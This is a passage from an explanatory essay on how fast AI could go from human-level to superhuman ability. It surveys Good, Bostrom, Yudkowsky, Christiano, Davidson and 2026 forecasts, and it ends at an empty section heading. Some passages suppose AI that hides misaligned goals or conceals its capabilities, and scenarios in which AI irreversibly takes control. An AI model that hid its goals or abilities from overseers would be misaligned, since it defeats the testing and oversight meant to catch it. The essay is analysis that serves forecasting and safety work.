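# How fast AI could take off, and whether the pace depends on particular people

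## What takeoff speed means and why individuals enter into it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to abilities far above any human's in nearly all fields. Takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. A hard (or fast) takeoff lasts from minutes to months and gives little warning. In a slow (or gradual) takeoff, weaker systems visibly speed up research and the economy first, though the process may still be quick by historical standards. Some people expect no takeoff, and think AI will make research modestly faster or just keep it from stagnating.

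Takeoff speed determines how long anyone has to react and how much a small lead is worth. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence, illustrates this with military technology. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in military technology, the country in front can probably impose its will on everyone else, but it can't if the military lead is also only about six months.

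### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In the full passage, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints, Good added that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

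*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), a forerunner of the paper, describes the mechanics in more detail. Good supposed that someone could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant far faster than progress had ever been in any science, with giant strides every month on problems including medicine.

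This argument gives a direction but not a speed, because it doesn't specify how much better each machine is than its designer or how long each round of design takes. If each round took ten years, the explosion would take generations. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first gain. Economists treat this as a question about returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given amount of research effort produces. Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that there was none. There is a different doubt in an editor's note at the end of the 1962 piece, which is that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

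### Three measures of speed

People who argue about fast and slow takeoff often measure different things. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) lists about a dozen senses of the word. The three measures that matter most here are elapsed time, departure from trend, and effect on world output.

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is elapsed time. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted calendar time from a roughly human-level system to one "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff on this scale takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. But two people who foresee exactly the same events could report different speeds if they choose different endpoints. Planned Obsolescence notes that the people who expect artificial general intelligence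 (AGI) within a year or two tend to have a mild version of it in mind, which lengthens the takeoff they then predict.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoff, measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to when it could do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

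A departure from trend, or discontinuity, is an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what people would have expected from the earlier trend. This definition comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, which measures the jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In one series of ratings for chess programs, the 2007 jump was worth a bit over five years. A feedback loop in which AI improves AI is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, although it might feel like one from outside.

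OpenAI's safety rules include a related measure, which applies to the pace of progress over months and not to a single jump. As *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes them, the rules set a "critical" threshold at AI that produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. The example is a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in four weeks. The post objects that nobody can measure this, because OpenAI never defined what counts as a generation. That seems right, and trend measures in general have this weakness because somebody has to choose the trend.

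Measuring takeoff speed by world output avoids arguments about what intelligence is. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so on this path the world would already look very strange before the fastest growth began. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of past output for times when output doubled over some period before it had completed a doubling over four times that period. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture.

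A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's test and still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because total output goes from twice human output to four times. Four years before that doubling begins, AI produces about 1% of what humans do. Total output almost doubles over those four years, and a little growth in human output is enough to push it past double. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI goes from about 1% of human output to 300% in five years.

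### A smooth takeoff that takes nine months

An invented timeline shows how the measures can differ. Suppose that humans alone would advance AI research at a single "old pace", and that from the start of 2031 AI help doubles the actual pace every quarter. Suppose also that AI matches human researchers on July 1, and that getting from there to far-superhuman AI would take fourteen years at the old pace.

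| Quarter | Pace (old pace = 1) | Years of old-pace progress made |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2031 | 2 | 0.5 |
| April–June 2031 | 4 | 1 |
| July–September 2031 | 8 | 2 |
| October–December 2031 | 16 | 4 |
| January–March 2032 | 32 | 8 |

The last three rows add up to fourteen years, so takeoff is over in nine months, which is "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. Each quarter doubles the one before, with no jump in the table. Whether this departs from trend depends on who extrapolated the trend and when. A forecaster who extended the old pace from 2030 would be wrong by more than a decade, while one who had noticed the doubling by June 2031 would be about right. World output might barely have changed by March 2032 if the laboratories had used their AI for more AI research instead of for factories or medicines.

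The numbers in this table are chosen for easy addition, and whether anything like them is plausible is a separate question. But serious forecasters do think progress could be both continuous and fast. In Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), Davidson expected no break in the trend and still thought AI could go from expert-level research ability to being able to overthrow humanity in less than a year. Astral Codex Ten compares this to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski down.

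### Timelines are a different question

Timelines are about when takeoff starts. Good's 1962 guess of 1978 was badly wrong, but that error has no bearing on how fast takeoff would be once such a machine existed. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, combined the two questions in a grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination, partly because an early start would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of existing computing power that a new system could use.

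Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained that newcomers hear "slow takeoff" as "a long time from now", when it may well mean the reverse. If weak AI already helps to build stronger AI, progress speeds up earlier, and human-level systems arrive sooner than they would if AI contributed nothing until the end. Planned Obsolescence instead expects slower takeoffs to go with longer timelines. The two claims are compatible. For a given difficulty of the problem, human-level AI arrives sooner if the acceleration starts earlier. But if AI research is harder than people think, human-level AI arrives later and the takeoff is also slower.

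### What goes into AI progress

Progress in AI depends on a few inputs. Research labor is thinking up experiments, writing the code and interpreting the results. Compute is the hardware, and the operations it performs, for training, testing and running AI systems. Data is what the systems learn from. Bostrom thought existing human writing might make some gains very easy, since a capable system could read the whole internet quickly. But a commenter on the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* pointed out that a system would probably have read most of it by the time it became capable.

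Algorithms, the methods by which a system learns and works, differ from the other inputs because labor and compute produce them. A researcher who thinks of a better training method has to test it on chips. If it works, the laboratory can reach the same capability with less compute. Forecasters therefore often use "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times more effective compute than training AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. Some of that increase could come from chips and some from better algorithms.

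AI is unusual because compute can also turn into labor. Davidson illustrated this in 2023 with a calculation based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or some 3 × 10¹⁸ a second over an assumed four months. The trained model needs about 10¹² operations to produce one token, a fragment of a word, so the chips that trained it could have produced about three million tokens a second. That is enough to work on 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each. Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and ten times the training data. Training such a model would take a hundred times more compute and running it only ten times more, so the chips used for training could handle ten times as many tasks with each generation, reaching tens of millions after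 two. If the copies of the model working on these tasks each did research as well as an average OpenAI researcher, OpenAI's research staff would have grown from hundreds to tens of millions.

It is much less certain how much faster the research would then go, since the copies would also need chips for their experiments. The conversion has already begun. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labor. OpenAI also said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A workday of agent effort may not be worth a workday of human effort, so the figure is weak evidence of pace. It does mean that a laboratory's research labor now depends partly on how many chips it has.

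### Where individuals come in

How much any one person can matter depends on which input sets the pace. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) described the long-running disagreement as one between those who expect a breakthrough within a small group and those who expect a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm.

Suppose the small group is right. In Bostrom's version, "one key insight long eludes programmers" while everything else falls into place, so when somebody has it, AI leaps from below human level to far above. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of an effort to map these arguments, reasons that such a jump would very likely leave one project alone in front, because presumably one project gets there first. It would then matter a great deal who was on that project, whether outsiders could tell what they had found, and what they chose to do with it.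 Powered flight went a little like this. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* says the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a short time partly because so little of the world's research effort was going into flying.

Now suppose that progress comes from thousands of modest advances, each of which needs chips to test. Christiano suspects as much, saying that in big industries it is "pretty rare to find small ideas" with big effects. If one researcher quits, somebody else will then probably make the same advance before long. Watching particular people would reveal little, and physical inputs would be a better target for anyone who wanted to change the pace. Chips and data centers are expensive, bulky and countable, whereas people can take ideas with them when they leave. Altman's 2023 essay, in the version on OpenAI's site, suggested two measures focused on physical inputs: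 an agreement among the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increase the compute for new models, and government insight into training runs above a certain scale.

Speed alone does not distinguish these cases. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AI could make the economy double within months, but that no single project would pull far ahead of the rest. That would be an extremely fast takeoff with no decisive individual. A person could also matter without having any special insight. Davidson pointed out that laboratories could choose not to use their AI to speed up AI research, at least once it became powerful enough. A handful of executives make that choice, and it is not determined by the number of chips in the world.

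## The case for a sudden takeoff

The best-known defenders of the sudden-takeoff view are Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether AIs could improve their own abilities very quickly, a process nicknamed "foom".

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described a typical case. A company, university or government improves its AI until it starts a chain of self-improvements that doesn't level off. The cause might be a basic breakthrough, or somebody with money running an existing method on far more hardware than anyone had tried. The AI uses computers it already has or can rent, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. Somewhere between seconds and years later, it can design molecular machinery, and what happens next depends mostly on its goals.

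### From chimpanzees to humans

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout. The two lineages separated only a few hundred thousand generations ago, yet only humans have been to the Moon. This suggests that a modest change in a mind's design can make an enormous difference to its abilities.

Yudkowsky also uses human evolution as evidence about diminishing returns. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder to find than the last, the second stage should have taken far longer than the first. Selection for intelligence may have grown stronger over time, which would hide some diminishing returns, but population genetics limits how much. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about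 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs 875 generations. One with an advantage a hundred times smaller has a 0.06% chance and needs about 87,500 generations. If the benefit of each mutation had shrunk that much, human brains would nearly have stopped improving.

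Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability. Simple changes might have made them much better at science or at passing on knowledge, but selection would not have favored those changes until they helped survival. AI developers optimize for usefulness throughout, so they should pick up such improvements as they go. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this to a company that had forgotten to have a sales department. It could go from almost no sales to millions overnight by starting one, but only because its chief executive had ignored profit for years. Christiano's reply doesn't require developers to be cleverer than evolution. It depends on what they select for, as a commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* points out.

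Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are of little use because they aren't general. Evolution selected human minds for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the same abilities turned out to be enough for building nuclear plants. So some designs open up many fields at once, and AI researchers could come across one. He conceded that the path would look somewhat different if people were aiming for generality.

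In his reply, Christiano offers another explanation for the same facts. The human case still shows that such designs exist, but it provides little evidence of how suddenly people looking for one would find it. Alexander also came to think that the comparison shouldn't carry much weight. Even *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticizes Christiano's reply, reports only a small shift toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

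### Improvement that compounds

Natural selection improved human brains. People have since used their intelligence to invent farming, science and computers, but not to redesign their own neurons. An AI could use each gain in ability to find the next one.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

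The length of each round would matter for AI too. A gain of 0.1% an hour, constantly reinvested, compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year, compared with a hundredfold for a process that delivers one hundredfold gain a year. For this reason Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to work on its code before chip factories.

Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001 behave completely differently. That is true, but the rising number of neutrons also gives a warning as k approaches 1. One neutron leads to a total of about 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Whether a similar warning would help with AI depends on how long AI takes to cover the equivalent stretch, which we can't infer from the reactor.

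### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom expressed the same idea as a relation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, most of the effort comes from people. After a point Bostrom calls "crossover", most of it comes from the system itself.

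For an example past crossover, suppose that a system's ability, I, starts at 1. People supply a steady 0.2 units of effort, and the system supplies I units, which is five-sixths of the total at the start. If R is recalcitrance and time runs in years, ability grows at a rate of (I + 0.2)/R. The result depends on what happens to R:

| Recalcitrance | Time to double ability | Time to reach 100 times the starting ability |
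|---|---|---|
| Falls as ability rises (R = 1/I) | 5 months | 11 months |
| Stays constant (R = 1) | 7 months | 4.4 years |
| Rises with ability (R = I) | 11 months | 98 years |

If recalcitrance stays constant, people working without the system's help would need five years for the first doubling. The time to the first doubling is fairly similar in all three cases, but the time to a hundredfold gain ranges from under a year to about a century. Someone watching the first few months would struggle to tell which case they were in.

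Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might well drop around human level. He also thought people overestimate it, because the distance between a dull person and Einstein looks large to humans but may be tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees.

The relation is true by definition, as *Superintelligence 6* notes, so the argument rests on the assumptions about recalcitrance and crossover. The post gives a reason to doubt that crossover would come soon after human level, using Google as an example. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come only about 0.05% sooner. A product has to do a large share of its maker's work before this feedback matters.

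Bostrom also expected a promising system to attract more people and money before crossover. That seems likely, but more money may not speed up progress proportionally. Funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but the post found surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of technical progress.

### Thresholds

The feedback could be absent for a long time and then start abruptly. Programmers can run an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code, but that doesn't set off an endless chain of improvements. Yudkowsky suggests that mice would similarly do little better than chance at redesigning mice. On this view, people have to make nearly all the improvements until the AI is good enough at computer science for its own improvements to build on each other. His median guess was that this threshold is well above a better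 compiler but well below a sped-up team of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. If so, the AI would need to be much less capable than the machine Good had imagined.

Bostrom described how progress toward such a threshold could stay hidden. In his example, an AI has a set of specialized methods and a general reasoning component, and uses whichever gives the better answer. While the general component is worse, improving it has no visible effect. Once it overtakes the specialized methods, the whole system starts to improve at the pace the component had been improving all along.

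Christiano replies that a slightly worse version of a useful thing usually comes first, and people use it. In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky answers that weaker AI might not visibly change the world, because governments can hold up technologies like self-driving cars for years and an AI might conceal what it can do. But regulation probably wouldn't keep weaker AI from affecting AI research, since a laboratory doesn't need a license to use a coding assistant. The evidence on AI research favors Christiano. In 2021 he expected coding assistants to start out almost useless and improve gradually, and OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on AI agents before any takeoff. A sudden takeoff could still begin at a higher threshold, such as when AI no longer needs people to choose which experiments to run.

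### Unused hardware

If researchers lack only the right method, unused computing power can build up while they look for it, which Bostrom called a hardware overhang. He pointed out that if a human-level program ran on one personal computer, a team could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. Scaling up a program that already needed a supercomputer would be far more expensive. Yudkowsky adds that more hardware makes each improvement in the algorithms more valuable, so hardware alone might push k above 1, as extra uranium bricks did in Chicago.

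The main reply, in the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, is that developers would already have used cheap hardware on the way to human-level AI. Another commenter suggested that a system might be unable to use that hardware until it crossed some threshold, but conceded that somebody would then have to explain the threshold.

The main reply has mostly proved correct for large models. Developers already train them on huge clusters of chips and vast amounts of text, so less of either sits unused. But training creates a new kind of reserve, because the day it ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the large number of copies that Davidson calculated.

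### What large models changed

In 2013 Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and thought it "entirely pointless" to predict AI's arrival from hardware trends alone. Large models have since gained much of their ability from scale. By 2021 he was describing models like GPT-3 as broad but shallow, and argued that somebody could still find a method with the deeper generality that humans have.

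Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario also had an AI solve protein structure prediction on its way to great material power. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem in 2020, but it was a specialized program and no general takeoff followed. Yudkowsky counts AlphaFold 2 as evidence for sudden progress because it surprised specialists. It is better evidence for jumps within one field than for a jump across all fields at once.

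The route to self-improvement also looks different now. The AI imagined in 2013 would rewrite its own software, perhaps testing each change within seconds. A large model's abilities lie mainly in billions of trained numbers, and making a substantially better model usually takes a long training run on expensive chips. Some changes are quicker, such as giving the model better tools. Improvements could still compound, but the longer rounds make the shortest timescales harder to believe.

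### Why a small project could matter

If these arguments are right, a small group with the missing insight could get far ahead of the rest of the world before anyone else noticed. Yudkowsky notes that China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could import knowledge that already existed elsewhere. He contrasts this with chimpanzees, which couldn't catch up with early humans because human genes didn't spread to them. A project that keeps its discoveries secret, or whose methods don't work in anyone else's system, would be more like the early humans, so a lead of seven days could grow into a large technological gap.

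Yudkowsky argues that one project could outdo the whole world's research because humanity's combined thinking is less impressive than its numbers suggest. Few people work on any given problem, they repeat each other's work, and they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. Garry Kasparov, for example, won a chess match against "the World".

Hanson objects that improvements would spread between projects. Yudkowsky partly agreed. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared improvements, which shifted him "significantly" toward thinking that Hanson's outcome was possible. Large models strengthen the objection, since the leading laboratories use broadly similar methods and a small group can't easily afford the computing power these models require. Such a group would now need an insight that greatly reduced the need for chips, or a way to get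 enough chips before its rivals understood what it had found.

Yudkowsky concluded that to stay ahead, a responsible project mainly needs the smartest researchers if better algorithms matter more than hardware, and the most computing power if hardware matters more.

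## The case for a fast but gradual takeoff

A takeoff can be fast even if it doesn't depend on a missing insight or a threshold. If each improvement in AI speeds up research a little, the next one comes a little sooner. The time between improvements can then shrink from years to weeks, with no clear starting point. The best-known version of this view is Christiano's, from 2018. Later forecasters have mostly kept his mechanism, but many expect a faster takeoff than he did.

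### Christiano's test

AI that can make the world economy grow by 50% a year should exist before AI that can make it grow by 100% a year, and Christiano thought the gap would probably be years. This is the reasoning behind his test, which is whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling for the same reason. He gave about a 30% chance that output would double in a single year without first completing a four-year doubling.

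Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than the growth we are used to. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, world output takes 23 years to double. Even at the 5% or so of the boom after the Second World War, it takes 14. Christiano called a four-year doubling slow only by comparison with the rival view that the world will look fairly normal until one project builds overwhelmingly powerful AI. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the two sides disagree mostly about what happens before powerful AI exists. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. Whoever built the strongest AI would face competitors whose economies and militaries were nearly as strong.

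In 2021, at the request of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay in an online chat. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this phrasing "disingenuous", because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to be further off, so the large effects they predict would come later, counted from 2021. On the graph he thought correct, the slow curve starts rising shortly before the fast one peaks, and peaks after it. This is a fair complaint about dates, but it doesn't affect Christiano's main prediction that useful weaker AI comes first.

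A bigger problem is that the test depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI. If AI that beats every expert arrives eighteen months after the first really useful systems, those systems won't have had time to double world output over four years, so a takeoff made entirely of small steps could fail the test. A takeoff could also pass for the wrong reason, if factories and power plants took so long to build that output went through a four-year doubling after superintelligence already existed. Most later work therefore focuses on AI research itself.

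### Davidson's model

Suppose AI research consists of many tasks that each take people the same amount of time. AI does some of them almost instantly, and people move to the rest. When AI does half the tasks, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 98% fifty times. If AI took on another 2% of all the tasks each month, research would take 25 months to double in speed, another 20 to reach ten times its original speed, and only four more to reach fifty times. AI improves at the same rate throughout, but by the last four months so little human work is left that removing a bit more speeds up research a lot.

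Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, develops this idea in much more detail. It accounts for how many copies of an AI the available chips can run, and lets plentiful labor on some tasks partly make up for a shortage on others. Davidson treated takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. He put it at 10,000-fold but thought it could be anywhere from tenfold to 100-million-fold.

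The speed depends on three things that multiply together: the quality of the algorithms, the computation a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. Davidson estimated that, without help from AI, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year at first, and about two and a half times a year once a single training run could no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. He then made the calculation more realistic in stages.

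| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, no help from AI | 8 |
| Fuller model of investment, no help from AI | 12 |
| Same model, with AI helping in research and the economy | 5 |
| Median when all the uncertain inputs vary | 3 |

Help from AI therefore cuts the takeoff from twelve years to five in Davidson's best-guess case. The final drop to three comes partly from cases where AI research is easier to automate than other work, so AI already does most of that research by the time it can do 20% of the tasks in the wider economy. Davidson's personal estimate was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. He made this range wider than the model's because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress, as well as delays in training and deploying systems.

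Astral Codex Ten reproduces Davidson's rough calculation of why he expected superintelligence within a year of AI that can do everything. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 years of work. If doubling is a hundred times harder by the time AI can do everything, it takes four million. A developer using a tenth of its training chips might run 100 million AI researchers, who would finish that work in about two weeks. Davidson's own estimate was about a month. Both figures assume that 100 million researchers can divide the work without getting in each other's way, which is doubtful.

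The model's dates now look too late. It gave a median of 2043 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and Davidson guessed that investors would fully wake up to AI around 2034. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that compute and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and that his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. This probably means a shorter takeoff too, because the time from 20% to 100% can't be longer than the time left until 100%. But Davidson's fastest cases relied on developers having plenty of room to spend more on chips, and they have since used up some of it.

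Davidson's model can't settle the argument with Yudkowsky because it assumes that some large amount of compute would have been sufficient even with 2020 algorithms, and that capability rises smoothly with research effort. Yudkowsky's side expects somebody to find a different kind of AI that makes such compute estimates irrelevant, which the model can't represent.

### From automated coding to superhuman experts

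The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, ended with either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its model of takeoff starts with an "automated coder", which can replace a project's entire coding staff while people still choose the experiments. AI then improves at "research taste", the ability to pick good directions and learn the right lessons from results, until it matches the best human researcher. After that, AI can do the research without people. The next milestone is AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work.

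The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the time from automated coder to this expert-beating AI at 1.5 years, if nobody slows down. The group gave the number "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about takeoff speed, so 1.5 years is best read as a plausible middle case. It fits the odds that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, published in December 2025. He gave a 30% chance that AI would get from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three years. In some of the group's simulations, AI went from matching the best researcher to superintelligence within months, and in others progress stalled until developers got more compute.

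In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model to include the time needed to train a new system before a software improvement can be used, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Another forecaster there, Brendan Halstead, also allowed a 25% chance that unmodeled steps that must happen one after another would make takeoff last at least six months. Meanwhile, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the expected start of takeoff closer, bringing Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

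### Wider support in 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limits its usefulness. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. He now expects superintelligence by 2030.

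Patel still thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) writes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because a computer can check many of its results, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining mediocre elsewhere. It could then make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the systems it produced would be good at other things too.

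Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat on. Patel replied that better learning methods tend to carry over from one task to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works for images and much else. He also paid for a study of training data from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better machine-written text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects. This is a good answer for pre-training, but it is less convincing for jobs like video editing, where somebody still has to decide what counts as good.

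Support has also come from people inside the leading laboratories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that AI could soon compress years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research group, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI. They also include Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft's chief scientific officer) and Jack Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic), as reported in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026). Davidson is an author too, so the paper isn't independent support for his model.

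They propose a feedback loop in which better AI amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better AI. They focus on software because a developer can use an improved system for research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, so those chips could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than current AI.

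Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They are less confident that this would set off an explosion. They say "preliminary evidence" supports the idea, but they call that evidence mixed and partly indirect. They list four things that could prevent an explosion: diminishing returns, shortages of compute or data, tasks that AI can't do, and steps that take time, such as training runs. If returns to research are as high as the limited data suggest and nothing else gets in the way, they calculate that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

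### How much warning it would give

If takeoff is gradual, people will see weaker versions of the dangerous systems first. They can test safety methods on these versions, learn from accidents that aren't catastrophic, and debate laws based on evidence. Several developers will probably have similar capabilities, so rivals and governments will have some idea of what the leader can do.

But most of the evidence might be inside a few companies. Planned Obsolescence contrasts two kinds of takeoff. In one, software drives progress, and physical technology hardly changes until AI is far beyond human ability. The other also requires automating factories and chip production, so outsiders would see robots and new industrial plants along the way. In the software case, they might notice little except better products, and Chan and colleagues warn that developers could automate much of their research without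 anyone outside knowing.

Even people who saw the signs might not have time to act on them. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that a few months would probably be too short to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. A capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so ordinary testing might not reveal them. Developers would probably have to stop several times and repeat training runs with a different design, and safer methods may also be slower.

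In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan makes a rough estimate of how long safety research would take in the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Without protection, the most capable model in this scenario carries a monthly risk about 57 times higher than a limit of roughly 1%. Safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times to meet the limit. If a laboratory used all its compute for safety, each halving would take about three months, for a total of about 17 months. That is nearly the whole takeoff, and it would leave no compute for building the model. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

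AI could speed up the safety work too. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve the problem in a decade, but that a billion AI researchers of human ability, thinking a hundred times faster than people, might solve it in a few years. He says this depends on those AI researchers being aligned and honest themselves, which would be hard to check quickly.

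## The case against an intelligence explosion

People who doubt an intelligence explosion often doubt different things. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates three claims that many people in AI safety hold together. The first is that AI will do most AI research within a few years, greatly speeding up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. But even if AI took over all AI research, progress could still slow down because the research had become so much harder. Superintelligence could also arrive while hospitals and courts carried on much as before.

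People also use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently, which adds to the confusion. Researchers at METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, found that some people use it for any feedback in which AI's abilities help improve AI, which is already happening. Others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves without human help. So two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, for example, expected AI tools to help bring a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff. METR's researchers avoided the term and asked how strong the feedback is.

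### A loop that may be too weak

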